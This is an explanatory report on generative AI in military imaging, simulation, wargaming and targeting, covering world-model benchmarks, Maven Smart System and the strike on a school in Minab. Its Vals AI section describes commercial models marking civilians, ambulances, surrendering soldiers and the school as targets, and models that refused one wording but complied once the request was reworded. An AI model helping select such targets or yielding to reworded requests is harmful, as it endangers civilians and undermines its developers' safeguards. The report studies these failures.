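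A vehicle's infrared image depends on its recent activity and exposure to sunlight. Driving warms the engine, exhaust and tracks, and sunlight warms one side of the hull. A tank that has stood all night may be almost as cool as the grass. A synthetic image with a glowing exhaust and a cold engine cover may look right but show a state that the vehicle is never in.

Programs that translate photographs into infrared images are limited because a photograph may not show whether an engine is hot. Suppose half of a program's training photographs show tanks with the engine running, whose engine covers have an infrared brightness of 200, and half show tanks with cold engines, at 100. If the photographs look the same, a program that minimises squared error will predict 150, which matches no tank in the collection but gives an average squared error of 2,500, compared with 5,000 for a prediction of 100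 or 200. A diffusion model would tend to produce either 100 or 200, which looks more realistic but is wrong half the time. Recording the engine's state with each training image would solve this, but it requires the careful data collection that translation was supposed to replace.

The problem is smaller for subjects whose temperature varies little. Debuysère and colleagues describe a method that generates matching visible and infrared images of people, whose skin has a much narrower temperature range than an engine. They also note that Text2Earth, a general-purpose generator of satellite images, was trained on radar images that a program had translated from optical ones, so they lacked real speckle and distortion.

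In *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024), Mital, Malzard and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London and the US Army Research Laboratory improved infrared detection by changing 3D models, without using generators. They used infrared video of eight vehicles that the US Army had filmed from 1 to 2 kilometres away. The detector trained on 9,000 real images of vehicles oriented within 20° of two opposite directions, and was tested on images of vehicles at roughly right angles to these.

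With real images only, the detector's mAP50 was 90.0. The team imported free 3D models into a game engine, set by hand how much each surface glowed and reflected, and rendered 9,000 images to cover directions missing from the real images. Adding these images raised the score to 94.6.

To find the remaining errors, the researchers mapped which parts of each image most influenced the detector. It sometimes labelled an SUV as a BTR-70 armoured carrier because the SUV's hot bonnet resembled the carrier's exhaust. After they made the simulated SUV's surface less shiny, to match the real footage, these mistakes fell from 57 to 24. The ZSU-23-4, an anti-aircraft vehicle, has a hot engine panel that caused the same confusion. They made the panel much darker than it really is so that the detector would rely less on it. Either change alone raised the score to 95.7, and both together to 96.1.

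The darkened panel helped even though it was unrealistic. The last 1.5 points are probably optimistic, because the team used test images to work out what confused the detector and then measured the improvement on the test set. An army that has never filmed a vehicle from the side would have no such images to work from.

The study also leaves out the hardest part of thermal imaging. The researchers used only night footage, to avoid simulating sunlight, and the vehicles were driving, so their engines were warm.

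### Reading radar images with general-purpose models

General-purpose models can also read radar images, which requires no artificial pictures. Ramirez and colleagues adapted LLaVA-NeXT, an open vision-language model, by training small corrections equal to 0.06% of its parameters on 3,112 MSTAR images. They asked it to identify 11 targets (ten vehicles and a geometric test object). Accuracy averaged about 96% across several saved versions of the model, and the best reached 98%.

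The images came from MSTAR and had that dataset's usual problems as well as a new one. The model confused the BMP-2 and the BTR-70 most often. The team had used a separate program to convert the raw data for these two vehicles into pictures, and both came from a different site than most of the others. Ramirez and colleagues suspect that the model learned traces of the conversion or the site. The model also produced names of vehicles that do not exist, such as "D-72" and "DMP-28". After training on short descriptions, it nearly always responded to questions about whether a vehicle had wheels or tracks by repeating a description it had learned.

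The evidence is stronger for visual encoders, the parts of vision-language models that turn a picture into numbers. *SARVIA* (Li, Tian and Sun, 2026) compared encoders by fine-tuning each on the same labelled radar images to mark buildings, roads and vegetation. Scores measured the overlap between predicted and true areas, from 0 to 100. The encoder from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B, which had received no special radar training beforehand, scored 36.3. Two models built for satellite and radar images scored 34.7 and 33.1, after roughly 5,100 and 320 hours of training on one graphics card, respectively.

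Two further hours of training on unlabelled radar images raised the Qwen encoder's score to 39.7. The researchers had the model answer questions whose answers could be computed, such as which of two regions returned the stronger echo. The adapted encoder then beat the specialised models on six public radar benchmarks. *Lightweight Adaptation of General-Purpose VLMs for Multispectral and SAR Image Understanding* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that similarly light training raised another Qwen model's F1 score on satellite images from 0.59 to 0.85.

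Pretraining on photographs may even reduce a network's reliance on the background. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023), it raised a network's MSTAR accuracy from 55% to 98% and made the network rely less on the ground around the vehicle. Shaya found that SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, relied more on the background. With the vehicle blanked out, it still scored 79.2% on MSTAR, 6 points above a network pretrained on photographs.

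General-purpose models seem to be better at interpreting radar images than at generating them. A model can learn what radar echoes mean from real, labelled images, and its training on photographs gives it general skills such as separating shapes and textures. To generate a radar image, however, it has to produce the echoes, and photographs contain no information about how a T-72 reflects microwaves. The models therefore help most with radar data that an army already has.

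Even this advantage has limits for target recognition. The benchmarks in *SARVIA* concern land cover and objects such as bridges, oil tanks and airports, and none requires telling one military tank from another. No experiment has yet compared a fine-tuned general-purpose model with a simulator such as Salsa at generating images of military vehicles in new scenes.

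## Simulated environments and learned world models

A synthetic training image has to be right only for an instant. A simulator can also run forward in time, so that when a drone's steering software turns left, the view from its camera swings left too. Armed forces use simulation in four ways. It can produce images for training a detector, such as the rendered vehicles described earlier. It can train a policy, a program that chooses the next action from its sensor readings and improves by trial and error. It can test a finished system before anyone fields it. It can also let people rehearse a mission or play out a war. These uses need different kinds of accuracy:

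| Use | What has to be right | What matters less |
|---|---|---|
| Producing images | The object's shape and label in one frame | What happens in the next frame |
| Training a policy | How the scene responds to each action, over a whole mission | Photographic detail |
| Testing before fielding | Which conditions cause failure, with the same result on a second run | Scenery that doesn't affect the system |
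| Rehearsing a mission | The layout of the real place | Places far from the route |
| Gaming a conflict | How people on both sides decide | Graphics |

Visual quality matters less than one might expect when a policy is learning. In *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), Wang, Deng and colleagues at China's Academy of Military Sciences survey 200 papers and cite a benchmark in which attractive video did not guarantee that a simulated robot succeeded at its task. Correct responses to commands mattered more.

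Testing needs repeatability as well as accuracy. If a simulated drone crashes, engineers change the software and fly the same mission again, but they learn little unless the wind, the light and the other vehicles behave as they did the first time. A rehearsal has to reproduce the real streets. A wargame needs believable people, and *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (Cohen, 2026) doubts that software will supply them. Cohen argues that even a language model that could mirror human decisions in a game would fail to capture how odd people are.

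### Engineered simulators and world models

An engineered simulator keeps a list of everything in the scene. For a truck, the list might include its position, speed, mass and engine temperature. Many times a second, a physics program uses equations to update these numbers and checks for collisions. A sensor model then calculates what a camera or radar at a drone's position would record.

A world model learns from recordings how a scene changes over time and in response to actions. The kind that predicts video takes in recent frames and a command, such as "turn left", and generates the frames that should follow, often by diffusion. Wang, Deng and colleagues express the difference in two formulas:

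engineered simulator: S × A → Π(S × F)

world model: S × A → Π(S)

S is the set of possible states of the scene, A is the set of possible actions, and Π is a probability distribution over what comes next. F is the extra information that an engineered simulator returns at each step, such as the drone's position, depth readings, collisions, a reward signal, and the position and type of every other object. In a world model that predicts video, the state is often little more than recent frames, so locating a truck requires running a detector on the generated frames. This is a problem if the frames were meant to train a detector.

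Published world models usually lack this information. Among 163 papers that built one, Wang, Deng and colleagues found only six whose models let a user look up the state of named objects while the model runs. Only 20 offered a reward signal or something similar, which a policy needs in order to learn, and only 45 produced any sensor output beyond ordinary colour images.

Still, world models don't require anyone to model the terrain by hand, and their images can be very convincing. One model imitates the video game *Doom* at about 20 frames a second, and people shown screenshots could tell the imitation from the game only 58 to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A general model such as NVIDIA's Cosmos can also be fine-tuned for several purposes.

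### A truck behind a warehouse

Suppose a drone films a truck travelling at 5 metres per second as it passes behind a warehouse 50 metres long. The camera then turns away for six seconds. When it turns back, the truck has covered 30 metres, so it should still be hidden and should emerge at the far end about four seconds later. This happens in an engineered simulator because the program updates the truck's position whether or not the truck is in view.

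A simple world model might work from only the last four seconds of video. If the camera turns away from a moving truck for longer than that, the model's input has no frames showing the truck when the camera returns. The generated road may then be empty or have a different vehicle on it. A model that works from a longer stretch of video may instead wrongly put the truck back where it last appeared.

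This would do no harm in a set of single training images, but a policy trained to search for vehicles in such a world could learn that a vehicle out of sight no longer exists. If its reward depends on avoiding threats, it could learn to look away from them.

Developers have tried two main remedies. Some store the model's internal numbers from earlier frames and retrieve those that match the current viewpoint, although this information can fade over a long run. Others build a 3D map from the generated frames and use it when the camera returns. The map doesn't fade, but it works better for stationary objects such as warehouses than for moving ones such as trucks, because someone has to decide how moving objects change while out of view. Wang, Deng and colleagues describe a few systems that also keep objects moving while they are out of view.

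*MemoBench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models preserve objects while the camera is turned away. In each of its 360 clips, an object changes, and the camera pans away and then back. A game engine produced 196 of the clips, and the rest show real processes such as pouring powder. The team gave each of ten models a clip's first frame and a description, and seven of the models also accepted a camera path or similar commands.

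A separate general-purpose model then searched for the object in the frames after the camera's return. The score is the share of those frames in which it found the object, multiplied by its average confidence. The best model, HunyuanWorldPlay, scored 0.58 and the worst 0.16. LTX-Video scored 0.33, but it had barely moved the camera, so the object never left the picture.

These scores probably overstate the models' performance, because they require only a recognisable object of the right kind. A truck that reappeared on the wrong street would count. The team also asked yes-or-no questions about whether each object had kept its identity, path and state, and HunyuanWorldPlay passed 56% of them.

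### Longer runs

Developers describe much longer and smoother sessions. In a 2025 blog post, Google DeepMind said people could explore Genie 3's worlds for minutes, and the makers of the Matrix-Game series report about 40 frames a second at 720p. Wang, Deng and colleagues point out that developers who say their worlds stay stable for a minute mean different things by "stable", so nobody can compare the claims directly.

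*LongWM-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful independent comparison. It tests 12 interactive models on 300 tasks lasting one to three minutes. Half the tasks involve complicated steering, and half return the camera to places it has already shown. The table gives scores out of 100 for seven of the models. "Return" measures how closely a place resembles its first appearance, and "ongoing change" measures whether processes such as flowing or melting continue sensibly.

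| Model | Return | Physics | Ongoing change | Turns as commanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | – | 67 | 22 | – |
| HappyOyster | 63 | 51 | 22 | 93 |
| DreamX-World | 69 | 46 | 36 | 90 |
| Alaya-EVOKE | 69 | 63 | 30 | 43 |
| Lyra 2.0 | 80 | 37 | 13 | 96 |
| Cosmos 3 | 79 | 36 | 11 | 24 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 39 | 8 | 1 | 96 |

Genie 3 had the best physics score of the 12 models, but its public service stops after 60 seconds, so the testers could not measure how well it followed steering commands or preserved places when the camera returned to them. Matrix-Game 3.0 turned the camera almost exactly as commanded, but its world kept changing layout and ignored physics. Lyra 2.0 was best at preserving places on return, probably because it stores their shape in 3D. Its low score for ongoing change fits that design, since a stored map keeps things still.

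Cosmos 3 scores almost as high as Lyra 2.0 on returning to a place, but it followed fewer than a quarter of the commands to turn and produced the least motion of any model. Like LTX-Video, it may therefore score well partly because the camera hardly leaves the place it returns to.

No model scored above 36 for ongoing change, and eight scored below 20. This matters for simulating war, where smoke drifts, fires spread and dust settles. Places also changed gradually over repeated visits. For 10 of the 11 models with return scores, a place looked more like it had on the previous visit than on the first. If a drone kept circling a simulated village, the village would gradually turn into a different one.

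Gemini 3.1 Pro, another general-purpose model, scored physics and ongoing change using a checklist for each scene. Three people scored the outputs of ten of the models on 40 tasks, and their rankings closely matched the automatic rankings. Some of the testers work at Alibaba, which develops generative models, but the low scores are too widespread for this to matter much.

Drift is hard to avoid because each generated frame becomes input for the next. If a model had a 1% chance each second of making a lasting mistake, such as moving a wall, it would run for one minute without one 55% of the time and for three minutes only 16% of the time. Some developers train models on their own flawed output so that they recover better. A video can still collapse midway and look fine at the end, so *WorldRoamBench* (2026), which tests runs of up to a minute, measures drift in a window that slides along the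 whole video.

### Defence use of world models

Little defence use of world models is publicly documented. *3D and 4D World Modeling* (2025), a broad survey, has one sentence on the subject, which mentions simulating tactical operations, hazardous conditions and evacuations. The survey from the Academy of Military Sciences shows that Chinese military researchers follow the field, but its examples come from games, driving and robotics. The US Office of Naval Research helped fund the work on *MemoBench*, which likewise indicates only interest.

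The clearest practical example is defence against drones. *WorldUAV* (2026) describes a system that finds real videos on the web and uses a video model, HunyuanCustom, to add flying drones to them. A vision-language model chooses the scenes, plans the flight paths and checks the results, and the system also produces initial bounding boxes. Because the real video provides the background, the generator only has to keep a small drone consistent for a short clip. This is the least demanding of the four uses, and a detector trained on the clips never acts in the generated world.

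Researchers have also used world models to train drones to fly. Most of these models are small and predict a compact summary of the scene instead of a picture. The drone's control policy is trained on these predictions, which reduces the need for real flights. *AirDreamer* (2026) describes earlier work of this kind as mostly limited to structured places such as race tracks, and targets unknown, cluttered surroundings where a drone has to rely on its own depth sensor. Because such models learn one kind of task, their success is weak evidence of what general-purpose video models add.

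### Terrain from satellite images

Machine learning is more established in the engineered simulators that armed forces already use, because it can build their scenery. The University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies (ICT) has long recreated conflict zones for troops to practise in. According to *25 Years of Wargaming at ICT*, the institute's research led to One World Terrain, which became an official Pentagon programme.

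A newer product combines terrain from Blackshark.ai with a sensor simulator that the Australian company Aurizn developed with the Australian government's defence scientists. Software extracts ground height, buildings and vegetation from satellite and aerial pictures, then assembles a 3D scene and assigns a material to each surface, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Synthetic, real world terrain for Aurizn's Infinite Studio platform* (2026). The user picks an area, sensor type, time of day and weather, and receives simulated camera or infrared images of that place. The companies suggest using it to develop missile seekers, study camouflage, rehearse reconnaissance missions and train detectors.

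This design avoids the problem of the vanishing truck because AI supplies the scenery and an engineered simulator runs the scene, but the scenery can still be wrong. Aurizn's chief executive says the company has validated the simulator against real infrared cameras. That is evidence for the sensor model, but it doesn't show whether Blackshark.ai is right that a particular roof is metal. In infrared, the wrong material could make a building look bright when it should be dark. The announcement doesn't say whether the AI is generative, but pictures taken from above rarely show walls, so some street-level detail must be inferred.

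Other companies sharpen the satellite pictures themselves. Halldale's *AI Tool Upscales Satellite Imagery for Simulation* reports that the simulation company Quantum3D can increase their resolution up to four times in each direction. Its worldwide background imagery goes from 15 metres per pixel to 3.75, so each original pixel becomes 16. Only the original pixel was measured, and the software fills in the added detail from learned patterns.

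A truck covers about 20 square metres of a 225-square-metre pixel, so sharpening the image cannot reliably show whether one was there. Sharpening can make forest look realistic, which is what a pilot in a flight simulator needs from distant scenery. In a raid rehearsal, a plausible but invented gap between two houses could be worse than a blur, because the crew would plan to use it.

### Scenarios written by language models

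A wargame starts with a scenario that sets out who has moved which forces where and why. In *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Jensen, Atalan and Tadross argue that designers tend to write the worst case. If a game opens with China fully mobilised and US forces out of position, China wins, and the players learn mostly about the opening. A language model could write many different paths to war for the price of one, and the designers could see which decisions work across them. Games now cost from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. Language models could also play officials who are too busy to attend, or foreign officials who would never come.

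The proposal has a commercial side, since Tadross works at Scale AI, which sells AI services to the US government. It also depends on the scenarios differing from one another, and a hundred scenarios from one model may all share the same assumptions about how wars start. Newer image generators have a similar problem, producing attractive pictures that always place the object in the middle.

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, goes further, arguing that nobody should use such games to inform plans or policy without an auditable safety case, a documented argument that the use is safe. The difficulty is that a language model can both play a side and decide what happens. If a model playing one country orders a blockade, and a model acting as umpire rules that the other country's ships withdrew, the remaining players have to respond to an event that no calculation supports. Matlin warns that such rulings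 can lead to escalation, and that games can make a decision already made look like the result of analysis.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. They argue that nobody yet knows why AI players escalate and that somebody should find out. A better scenario might fix the problem if it comes from the wording of the rules, but not if it comes from the model's training text.

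US forces have been trying out more limited roles. According to Defense One (2025), Indo-Pacific Command planned to use AI reasoning models together with Thunderforge, a project that draws on modelling and simulation, in an exercise where headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. A Marine Corps tournament, due to run from December 2026 to April 2027, puts service members against an AI opponent in simulated battles with drone swarms and aircraft carriers. The opponent relies on game theory, according to *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026). A language model is used only afterwards, to discuss the game with players and point out their weaknesses, so its mistakes can mislead a player but cannot change the battle.

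### Ender's Foundry

In January 2026 the US Department of War announced an AI strategy with seven flagship projects, one of which, Ender's Foundry, focuses on simulation. *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* promises each project a single accountable leader and an aggressive timetable. It describes Ender's Foundry in one sentence, as an effort to speed up AI-enabled simulation and "sim-dev and sim-ops feedback loops" to stay ahead of adversaries that use AI.

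The announcement doesn't define those loops. Most likely, developers would try new systems in simulation before building them, then use results from real operations to correct the simulation. It is also unclear whether the project involves world models, engineered simulators or both.

Very little about the progress of Ender's Foundry is public. The Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office, which runs the seven projects, repeats the same sentence on its website and gives no milestones or results. It names an official who oversees all of the projects, but not the leader of Ender's Foundry. The project shows that the Pentagon considers simulation a priority, but so far provides no evidence that generative models have improved simulation.

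### Policies that learn a simulator's errors

Training by trial and error reinforces whatever behaviour scores well in the simulator, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. For example, if the simulator doesn't treat thin branches as solid, a drone policy will learn to fly straight through a wood because that is the quickest route.

Choosing the policy that scores best in the simulator makes this worse than ordinary inaccuracy. Suppose a team trains 1,000 versions of a policy, all of which would succeed on 70% of real flights. The simulator's estimate for each version is off by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The largest of the 1,000 errors is usually a little over three standard deviations, so the version that looks best will score about 86% in the simulator but still succeed on only 70% of real flights.

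Domain randomisation helps here as it does with images, except that teams vary the simulator's wind, masses and delays. This works best in an engineered simulator, where each of these is an explicit parameter. A world model's errors are harder to vary on purpose because no explicit parameters control them.

Tests on real hardware, the usual answer to such errors, reveal them before they do harm only if the tests are designed to do so. *UAVs Meet Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI for drones, separates hardware-in-the-loop tests from real flights. In the former, the drone's own computer runs the policy while a simulator supplies the sensor readings. This can show that the computer is too slow, but only a flight through a real wood would reveal the missing branches.

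Some policies from world models have been tested in the real world. Wang, Deng and colleagues report that V-JEPA 2, a model that predicts compact summaries of video, learned from over a million hours of internet video and 62 hours of robot recordings, then controlled a real robot arm that had supplied none of the data. But they found that almost no benchmark measures how well policies trained inside world models perform in the real world, so for most of these models, real-world performance has yet to be shown.

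Even real flights can miss rare failures. A drone that fails on one flight in a hundred has a 74% chance of completing 30 test flights without a failure. The tests also take place on a range in peacetime, and teams often turn to simulation for conditions they cannot stage there, such as an enemy who jams the signal and changes tactics.

A wargame has no hardware to test. Designers can replay a past war and compare the result with the record, but a language model's training text probably included the outcome.

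## Reading surveillance imagery with general-purpose models

News reports use "AI" for several kinds of software that handle surveillance images. A specialised detector marks objects in a picture, as Vezha does for Ukrainian drone operators. A vision-language model takes a picture and a question, and replies in words. A platform gathers detections, video, radar tracks and written reports and shows them on one map. A news report may therefore credit AI with a success or blame it for a mistake when no general-purpose model was involved.

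Detectors exist because people can't look at every image. In 2022 the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar said that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts.

In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson writes that computer vision is already good at spotting changes since an earlier image of the same place and at following objects such as ships over time. Pierson, a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite images for the US government, adds that American analysts still do much of this work by hand. One reason is the shortage of labels, which is worst for strike planning. For a report it may be enough to know that a vehicle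 is a tank, but a strike planner may need to tell a T-72 from a T-90.

### How a vision-language model reads an image

An image encoder cuts the picture into small squares, often 14 or 16 pixels on a side, and turns each square into a list of numbers. Another layer converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words. The model then processes the picture and the question as one sequence and produces the answer a piece at a time, with each piece depending on everything before it. It learned this from very large numbers of captioned pictures and from examples of questions with good answers.

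A general-purpose model needs no fixed list of classes, so an analyst can ask whether anyone has dug new earthworks along a road even if nobody has trained a detector for earthworks. But the same design makes some simple tasks difficult.

Small objects can disappear before the model processes them. A satellite image covering 3 by 3 kilometres at 30 centimetres per pixel measures 10,000 by 10,000 pixels, and many models shrink an image of this size first. At 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, a truck 8 metres long and 2.5 metres wide shrinks from about 27 by 8 pixels to less than 3 by 1. A 14-by-14-pixel patch then covers 42 by 42 metres of ground, and the truck fills about 1% of it.

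The analyst can avoid this by cutting the image into 100 tiles at full resolution and asking the model about each one. That takes 100 queries, and a truck on the edge of a tile may appear in two answers. A model that can run programs can crop the image itself, but it may skip the part that contains the truck.

Counting fails for a different reason. A vision-language model generates "37 aircraft" in the same way as the rest of its sentence, and nothing in the procedure ties the number to 37 objects in the picture. With a detector, a program can count the boxes and an analyst can look at each one. In 2024 two researchers at MIT found that GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model, described satellite images well but was poor at counting and locating things in them. GPT-4V is several generations old, so its scores are a weak guide to current models. A newer model can also run a detector and count the boxes,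 which makes the count as good as the detector.

Confident errors are harder to work around, because a vision-language model's answer comes without the confidence score that a detector gives each bounding box, and a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. The wording of the question can make this worse. For example, "What type of launcher is next to the hangar?" presupposes a launcher.

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes a test in which models had to work out where 6,000 ordinary Flickr photographs were taken, without tools or location data. One photograph showed a pub in Cape Town. Claude Mythos 5 located it correctly, but a more famous pub of the same name in New Zealand misled Claude Sonnet 5, which answered Wellington, and Claude Opus 5, which answered Melbourne.

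The overall results were still strong. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a median error of 37 kilometres and placed 24% of the pictures within 1 kilometre. The strongest players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing locations from street images, have a median error of 151 kilometres, although on different pictures and with the freedom to look around. An error of 37 kilometres is small enough to identify a region, which helps an intelligence service search for someone, but far too large for aiming a weapon. The pictures were also taken from the ground, and Anthropic notes that the test doesn't reproduce fixing a position quickly on a thinly populated battlefield.

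Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, considers generative models unfit for targeting because they fabricate outputs and are often about 50% accurate. That figure can't establish whether a given model is fit for targeting, since accuracy varies widely with the task and, as with the Qwen models, with fine-tuning. A strike planner would need to know the accuracy on the kind of image in use, and few such figures are public.

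### Maven Smart System

The Pentagon's main targeting platform, Maven Smart System, whose main contractor is the data company Palantir, grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an effort to apply AI to drone video. According to CSIS, US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has added many since. Detectors search live drone and satellite video and mark each possible target with a yellow box on the user's screen. In the same program, the user can select a box, compare the aircraft or weapons that could reach the target, order a strike and watch the result.

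Only some of this uses generative models:

| Part of the system | What it does | Generative model? |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-vision detections | Marks possible targets in video and satellite images | No |
| Strike options | Proposes and ranks aircraft or weapons for a target | CSIS describes only a recommendation algorithm |
| Assistants | Answer questions, analyse uploaded documents, suggest courses of action | Yes |
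| Disclosure tool | Helps staff share intelligence with allies | Yes, in its library of policies |

The language models came later, through a Palantir product called AIP, which has used Anthropic's Claude. A contract dispute has now put Claude's future in the system in doubt. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the NGA, said that language models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. Used this way, the language model works from the detectors' output and may never receive the image itself. If a detector labels a bus as a missile launcher, the language model can produce a well-written analysis based on that mistake.

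Most claims about the system's value concern speed. US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using it matched the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell of more than 2,000. An unnamed NGA official told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a fivefold increase. Round numbers from a single official are weak evidence, but they are among the few public estimates that separate the effects of the two technologies.

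CSIS writes that the system can speed up decisions without making analysis less rigorous. A strike on the first day of the war is evidence against this. Two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review described several preventable failures, including over-reliance on Palantir's software. Earlier reporting blamed outdated targeting data. The two explanations are compatible, because a platform that shows an old record quickly and neatly may discourage people from checking it. Neither explanation implicates a generative model in particular.

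Evidence from the years before language models is also discouraging. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early US use of AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. That harm rose after the AI was introduced, though the rise may have other causes, such as a change in the number or type of strikes.

### The Vals AI study

In November 2026 Vals AI, an American company that evaluates models, published tests of whether commercial models would help identify military targets. The report, *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, covers 14 models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

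For the first test, the company built a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine as a 3D scene, with trenches, villages, armoured vehicles, soldiers, civilians, journalists and ambulances. It placed almost 200 virtual cameras in the scene and asked models to mark targets in pictures from several kinds of drone. Models often marked civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or wounded as targets. Most of the drone pictures were synthetic, so some of these errors may have occurred because details such as raised hands were hard to make out.

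The second test was a long survey in which models reported whether people were visible in each drone picture. A simulated strike followed each positive report, and the model then received a picture of the aftermath. Most models continued the survey. In one run, GPT-6 Astra directed the drone through all 30 locations and received aftermath pictures following 20 of its reports.

The third test used real satellite images of Minab from 2024 and 2025, before the strike on the school, which stands beside a military complex. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports how often four of the models marked the school as a target. Each figure comes from 32 trials:

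| Model | Original request | Reworded request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 34% |

With 32 trials, the difference between 69% and 72% is a single trial. A result of zero is less reassuring than it looks, because a model that marked the school 9% of the time would still have about a one in 20 chance of never marking it in 32 trials.

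The Vals AI study did not measure targeting accuracy. Its figures for the school reflect both a model's willingness to mark targets and its ability to recognise a school. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in only 6% of its satellite trials, compared with 92% for Opus 5.5, according to NEWSru.co.il's *ИИ выбирал мирных жителей, скорые и школу в Иране* (2026). Opus 4.5 could therefore rarely have marked the school, however badly it read the image. To separate willingness from recognition, a tester would have to ask models to describe the buildings without any mention of targets.

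The school is also a single, famous case. The newer models' training data may have included news of the strike, which could help them recognise the school. Testing models on a few dozen less well-known schools, clinics and warehouses next to military sites would give a much better estimate of how often they confuse such buildings with military ones.

Safeguards were inconsistent. Terrill (2026) reports in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* that about half of the models identified targets when first asked, and that many that refused one version of a request accepted another. Vals AI encountered no separate filter that blocked its requests. Anthropic responded that the examples broke its rules and that it was developing further safeguards. OpenAI said it was updating its models' training to cover drones.

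Vals AI doesn't think general-purpose models are practical for live targeting yet, because they respond too slowly and need more computing power than a drone carries. It is more concerned that someone could use them to label large amounts of battlefield footage and then train a small detector that fits on a drone. At the speeds Panev and colleagues measured, a person could check a million proposed boxes in about 280 hours, compared with 7,200 to draw them by hand. The labels would include the models' mistakes, and the Vals AI results suggest that some of those would be civilians labelled as soldiers.

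### MizarVision and the US bases

MizarVision, formally Meentropy Technology, is a Hangzhou company founded in 2021 that publishes satellite images of military sites with the aircraft, ships and air-defence systems labelled. Business listings show that the Chinese government owns 5.5% of the company, according to *US Intelligence Says Chinese Satellite Imagery of Bases Is Helping Iran* (Zwartz and Calderwood, 2026). MizarVision is not part of the Chinese armed forces, but it holds a certificate that China requires of their suppliers.

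On 24 February 2026, MizarVision publicly posted the positions of Patriot air-defence systems at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, and on 27 February it showed dozens of aircraft there. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Less than 48 hours after the second post, Iranian forces struck the base and wounded a US service member, who later died. MizarVision kept posting during the war.

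The allegation that Iran used these posts to choose targets rests on unnamed officials. A source in the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Zwartz and Calderwood that the Pentagon believed Iran's Revolutionary Guard was using the posts, and that particular equipment became a target after MizarVision identified it. A US government source in Australia confirmed that this was in a classified assessment. The officials released no evidence that would let anyone check the claim. An Asia Times opinion article that takes the threat seriously calls the connection "unresolved by public evidence".

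The timing is weak evidence because Prince Sultan is a large, well-known base that Iran would probably have attacked anyway. The evidence would be stronger if Iranian missiles had hit a higher share of the aircraft and radars that MizarVision labelled than of similar ones it missed. Checking this would require a list of the damage, which the Pentagon has not published.

Iran also had other sources. *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran* (Vandermeersch, 2026) found detailed and potentially sensitive information about the same bases on ordinary mapping websites. *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (SatNews, 2026) points to Russian satellite imagery as another source. Maps are good enough for fuel tanks and hangars, but aircraft and mobile air defences move, so a labelled image of them is useful only until they do. Defense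 Secretary Pete Hegseth, asked about adversaries who pass information to Iran, said that US forces "move things around".

On 8 May the US government imposed sanctions on several Chinese companies, with assistance to Iran as the legal ground. The U.S. Department of State's *Fact Sheet* (2026) states that The Earth Eye "provided satellite imagery to Iran" and that Chang Guang, a satellite operator, collected images in response to Iranian requests. It states only that MizarVision published open-source images of US military activity. The department evidently treats publication as a form of assistance, but it does not claim that MizarVision dealt with Iran directly.

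China's foreign ministry called the publication of such images "a routine market practice". Liu reports in *Chinese company that tracked US bombers over Iran wears sanctions with pride* that MizarVision replied with a recruitment advertisement featuring the sanctions notice.

The source of the pictures is also unclear. MizarVision doesn't disclose it, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026) reports that some of the images appear to come from the American company Vantor and from Airbus. Vantor said it sells nothing to Chinese entities. Planet Labs, another American provider, said it had checked the wartime images and none came from its satellites. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute thinks MizarVision buys many of its images from Chinese satellite operators.

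In the images that press accounts call "AI-enhanced", the AI added labels and did not sharpen or alter the picture. Asia Times describes it as automated object detection, a type of specialised software that armed forces have used for years, and no public evidence shows that a general-purpose generative model produced the labels. The example is therefore relevant to the argument that commercial companies are spreading surveillance capability, but adds little to the argument about generative AI.

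Labels matter because, as Villanueva (2026) argues in *When Commercial Satellites Become Wartime Intelligence*, a raw image still requires an expert to interpret it, while a labelled one is closer to usable intelligence. How much they help depends on the reader. Iran's armed forces presumably have people who can recognise a Patriot battery, so the labels would mainly save them time, whereas a militia without analysts might gain an ability it would otherwise lack.

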